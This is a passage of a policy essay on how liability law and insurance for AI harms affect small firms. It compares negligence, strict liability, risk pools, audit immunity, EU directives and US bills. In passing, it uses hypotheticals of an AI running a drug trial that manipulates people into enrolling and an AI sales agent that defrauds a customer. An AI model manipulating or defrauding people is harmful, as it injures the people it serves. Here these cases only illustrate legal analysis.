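Armilla's pricing suits small firms because the premium is a percentage of fees, so a firm with a hundred customers pays no more per licence than one with a million. But the warranty protects the robot's buyer, not anyone the robot injures. For those injuries, the robot's maker would probably still depend on an ordinary liability policy, which may now exclude AI.

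The specialist market is also very small. Deloitte forecast in 2024 that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, growing by around 80% a year. If that growth started in 2024, the market was worth only about $43 million that year. Madhok and Lior's *AI liability in practice* (February 2026) still described much of the field as "unsettled", particularly for new and fast-changing uses of AI.

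Insurers are at least starting to get the data they lacked. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. The article also describes a study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, which found that judges had mostly applied existing legal doctrines. That makes claims easier for insurers to predict. A strict liability statute would be less familiar at first, but insurers would no longer have to guess whether a court would find a firm careless.

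### Paying twice to insure one injury

Abraham and Sharkey ask whether insurers will cover AI liability. Geistfeld, the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, asks whether the public should want to pay for so much of that insurance.

Many accident victims already have their own insurance. Suppose that $30,000 of the pedestrian's $40,000 loss is medical bills, and that the pedestrian has already paid for this treatment through health insurance premiums. Under strict liability, the courier company also needs liability insurance against the same bills and passes the cost on to its customers, so the public pays for two policies covering one injury. If half of each liability premium goes toward losses, customers pay $60,000 in premiums for every $30,000 of medical bills that the liability insurer covers.

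Negligence liability also causes some of this duplication, but strict liability causes much more because it makes companies pay for many more injuries. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI safer, since victims often can't prove negligence. On this argument, the public would still be worse off if the extra safety were worth less than the extra cost of insurance.

The cost of the duplication depends on the details of each policy. Some health insurers can reclaim what they spent from the damages their customer receives, which should hold health premiums down. But reclaiming that money wouldn't recover the other $30,000, which is the loading on the liability policy.

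Geistfeld's argument is about the cost to the public, not the size of firms. The extra cost would favour large companies only to the extent that they could avoid the loading by self-insuring.

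## Choosing a rule that leaves room for small firms

Legislators have options other than imposing strict liability for every AI harm or leaving the law alone. These options differ in how much of the harm firms pay for and how heavily the costs fall on small firms.

### Keeping negligence and product liability

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other firms build products on. Negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, partly because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

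Part of the argument is that developers can't charge for all the benefits their models provide. Suppose a developer could earn $10 million by releasing a model that finds security flaws. The public would gain another $30 million without paying for it, and criminals would use the model to do $15 million of damage. Society would gain $25 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $5 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, a court could count the public's gain when deciding whether the release was reasonable. The argument is strongest for free models, which small firms can build on.

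Under a negligence rule, a careful small firm doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so its victims bear the loss. The rule also doesn't discourage the firm from taking risks too often. Some victims of careless firms would go uncompensated as well. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. The customer would get nothing, because negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances.

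Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill that gap and to let a jury find for the victim when a model has clearly malfunctioned, even without other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version of the proposal would make the developer prove that it took care. That would bring negligence closer to strict liability, and a start-up with few records might lose a case that a large company with a compliance department would win.

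Zachary Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* gives three reasons against strict liability for all AI harms: an AI treadmill is less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, existing law handles new technology better than its critics think, and no theory of tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) justifies a separate system for AI. The third reason matters for competition, because a start-up with delivery robots would have to pay for accidents that a rival with careful human couriers would not. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because strict liability already costs the treadmill maker less, since treadmills injure fewer people.

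### Lior's later essay

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that existing tort doctrines can deal with AI. The essay remains consistent with the earlier call for strict liability. It calls negligence the wrong measure for now, since nobody agrees on what precautions an AI firm should take or how likely the harms are. Lior expects AI to follow a cycle in which the law applies strict liability to a new technology while its dangers are poorly understood, then shifts to negligence.

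Lior still favours starting with strict liability. The main change is that Lior appealed to legislators to establish it in the 2021 article, but in the 2024 essay doubts their expertise and relies on courts to adapt existing doctrines. Lior also now describes strict liability as a stage that could end as AI develops.

That timing is hard on small firms, because liability would be strictest when insurers have the least data and might ease only after the weakest firms had closed. However, Lior expects the designer, trainer or manufacturer to be the party in control more often than the operator in an AI agent's early years. This would help a small courier company that operates robots but hurt a small robot maker.

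Lior also suggests dividing damages among makers by market share when a victim can't identify the one responsible. US courts developed this approach for DES, a pregnancy drug that injured patients' daughters years later, when few could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. Lior thinks it could suit AI harms that take years to appear, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, and that it is more suitable because a few large companies dominate the industry.

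Under market-share liability, a firm with 1% of the market would pay $400 of a $40,000 loss. Because the payment grows with sales, the rule gives large firms no special advantage. But every firm sued would need a lawyer, and a careful start-up would pay for its rivals' mistakes. Courts have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond the drug DES, partly because it requires nearly identical products. Start-ups that resell the same model might meet that requirement, but makers of different robots probably wouldn't.

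### Strict liability for the most dangerous AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Weil objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In an AI case, they would ask whether the developer ran the standard safety tests without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

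Even strict liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the developer owns. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for near misses, on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The firm responsible would pay for those injuries and for the risk that such a system could have caused a catastrophe.

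The method depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $1 billion for any one accident, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court can add $500 million to the damages for each one, and the developer will face the full cost of the risk. If there are only 10, the court would have to add $50 billion each time, which the developer can't pay. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, regulators may have to approve AI systems before release, as they do new drugs.

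The delivery robot's manufacturer would probably stay under the ordinary rules, so Weil's proposal avoids most of the monopoly objection in markets where small firms are common. But it is hard to decide where the ordinary rules should stop applying, because Goldstein and Salib's evidence suggests that a rival can cheaply match a leading model within months. A threshold based on training costs would therefore miss some dangerous models. A threshold based on capability would protect victims better, but it could soon cover start-ups, which might then need insurance for the largest harm their models were likely to cause.

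Weil argues that strict liability would slow AI only when the expected harm rivals the benefits, which is when society should want caution. That argument holds if customers pay for the benefits, but not for the security model, whose benefits went mostly to people who paid nothing. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Punitive damages could discourage them further, since the best evidence against a developer might be its own report on a near miss.

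### Pools, caps and the nuclear precedent

The United States already combines compulsory insurance, a shared pool and a cap on liability for nuclear power, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these current limits for a single accident:

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Shared pool | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
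| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |

Together these come to just over $16 billion. If the money runs out, Congress has to consider whether to provide more.

In a $10 billion accident, the site's insurer would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million for each reactor. The owner that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than the others. Victims would be well compensated, but the owner would have less reason to prevent accidents than if it had to pay for all the damage. Weil rejects this model for frontier AI because it is designed to compensate victims, not to prevent disasters. Weil argues that nuclear regulators know how to make a power plant safe, but that nobody could yet write equivalent rules for AI.

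*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more favourable to sharing risk. Its proposals include an insurer owned by the AI industry and catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk of a disaster to investors. If a disaster would bankrupt the firm responsible, the rest of the industry would cover the remaining losses, which would give AI firms a reason to police one another.

How a small firm fared in such a pool would depend on how the firms divided the loss. Suppose the firms with 1,000,000 and 10,000 licences had to share a $10 million loss. If they split it equally, each would pay $5 million, five times the small firm's assets. If they paid in proportion to their licences, the small firm would owe about $99,000. The nuclear scheme charges equally per reactor but, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), leaves out reactors below 100 megawatts.

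A liability cap alone would favour large firms, because a cap of $500 million directly protects only firms with more than that to lose. It would help a small firm only if the firm bought insurance for very large losses, since the cap would limit the insurer's losses and could lower the premium. A state backstop wouldn't favour large firms in this way, but taxpayers would pay for the worst accidents and every firm would have less reason to prevent them.

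### Lighter rules for small firms

If a legislature exempted small firms from strict liability, some of their victims would go uncompensated, and large companies would have a reason to pass their most dangerous work to exempt firms, as Ringleb and Wiggins found in other industries. The exemption could also protect large companies from competition, because a start-up close to the size limit might decide not to grow.

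Counting a firm's parent and sister companies towards its size would stop a large company from using a small subsidiary to qualify as a small firm, but the company could still hire an independent contractor.

Relieving small firms of fixed costs while keeping damages the same would be safer. In the example of many minor accidents, the small firm paid $2 a licence in damages and $10 in legal and record-keeping costs. A government could reduce the $10 by offering free testing or accepting simpler records, without reducing victims' compensation. The firm would still pay for the harm its product did, so it would still have a reason to make the product safer.

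### Immunity in return for audits

Another option is to protect firms from lawsuits if they pass safety audits and disclose what they know. Ramakrishnan cites a milder version from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argued in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe.

Immunity would reduce the fear of lawsuits that, according to Ramakrishnan, keeps developers from looking for risks. But victims would bear the losses from any danger the auditors missed. Weil raises a similar objection to a proposal from Anthropic. Under that proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe only if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this contributed to the harm. AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so the best current practice may not be good enough.

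The audits would also favour large firms. If an audit cost $100,000 a year, the large firm could pay 10 cents a licence to avoid $2 in damages. The small firm would have to pay $10 to avoid the same $2, so it would do better to remain liable. Immunity would therefore give the large firm an advantage of $1.90 a licence. Strict liability for many minor accidents would give it no advantage if it added no fixed costs.

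Ramakrishnan would instead have government bodies or neutral experts check how developers investigate risks, while keeping liability as a backstop. Developers would then face the costs of both the checks and liability, though a legislature could limit the checks to frontier models, which would spare most small firms.

### EU and US law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability to software, including AI. It covers products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026. The pedestrian could claim from the robot's manufacturer without proving carelessness, but would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Unlike Lior's rule, the directive therefore doesn't make firms pay for every harm.

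It does make defects much easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for black-box systems, although member states can remove it for some products.

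Small firms get no general exemption, but one clause protects small software makers. Suppose a start-up supplies navigation software to a large robot manufacturer, and a fault in the software injures the pedestrian. A manufacturer that has paid the pedestrian can normally try to recover the money from the start-up. It can't do so if it waived that right in their contract and the start-up was small enough when it released the software. The size test includes partner and linked companies, so a large company's subsidiary wouldn't qualify. However, the manufacturer can refuse to sign the waiver, and the pedestrian can still sue the start-up directly.

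The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so a start-up using an exempt model could have to pay all the damages for the model's faults itself.

Member states can't cap what a manufacturer owes under the directive, but they can set up funds for victims of insolvent firms. By December 2030 the European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance, and its report should provide better evidence on Lior's second reply. Austria was not ready five days before the deadline, as its government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

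The EU has dropped a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts order AI providers to produce evidence and by presuming causation in some cases. The Commission decided that governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official in October 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

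US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims over AI under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Victims could sue developers for careless design, poor warnings or breaking an express promise. Developers could also be held strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. A small firm that substantially modified a developer's system could become liable too. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

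More recent proposals are narrower or closer to negligence. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Other senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, that could prevent a state from adopting strict liability for AI on its own.
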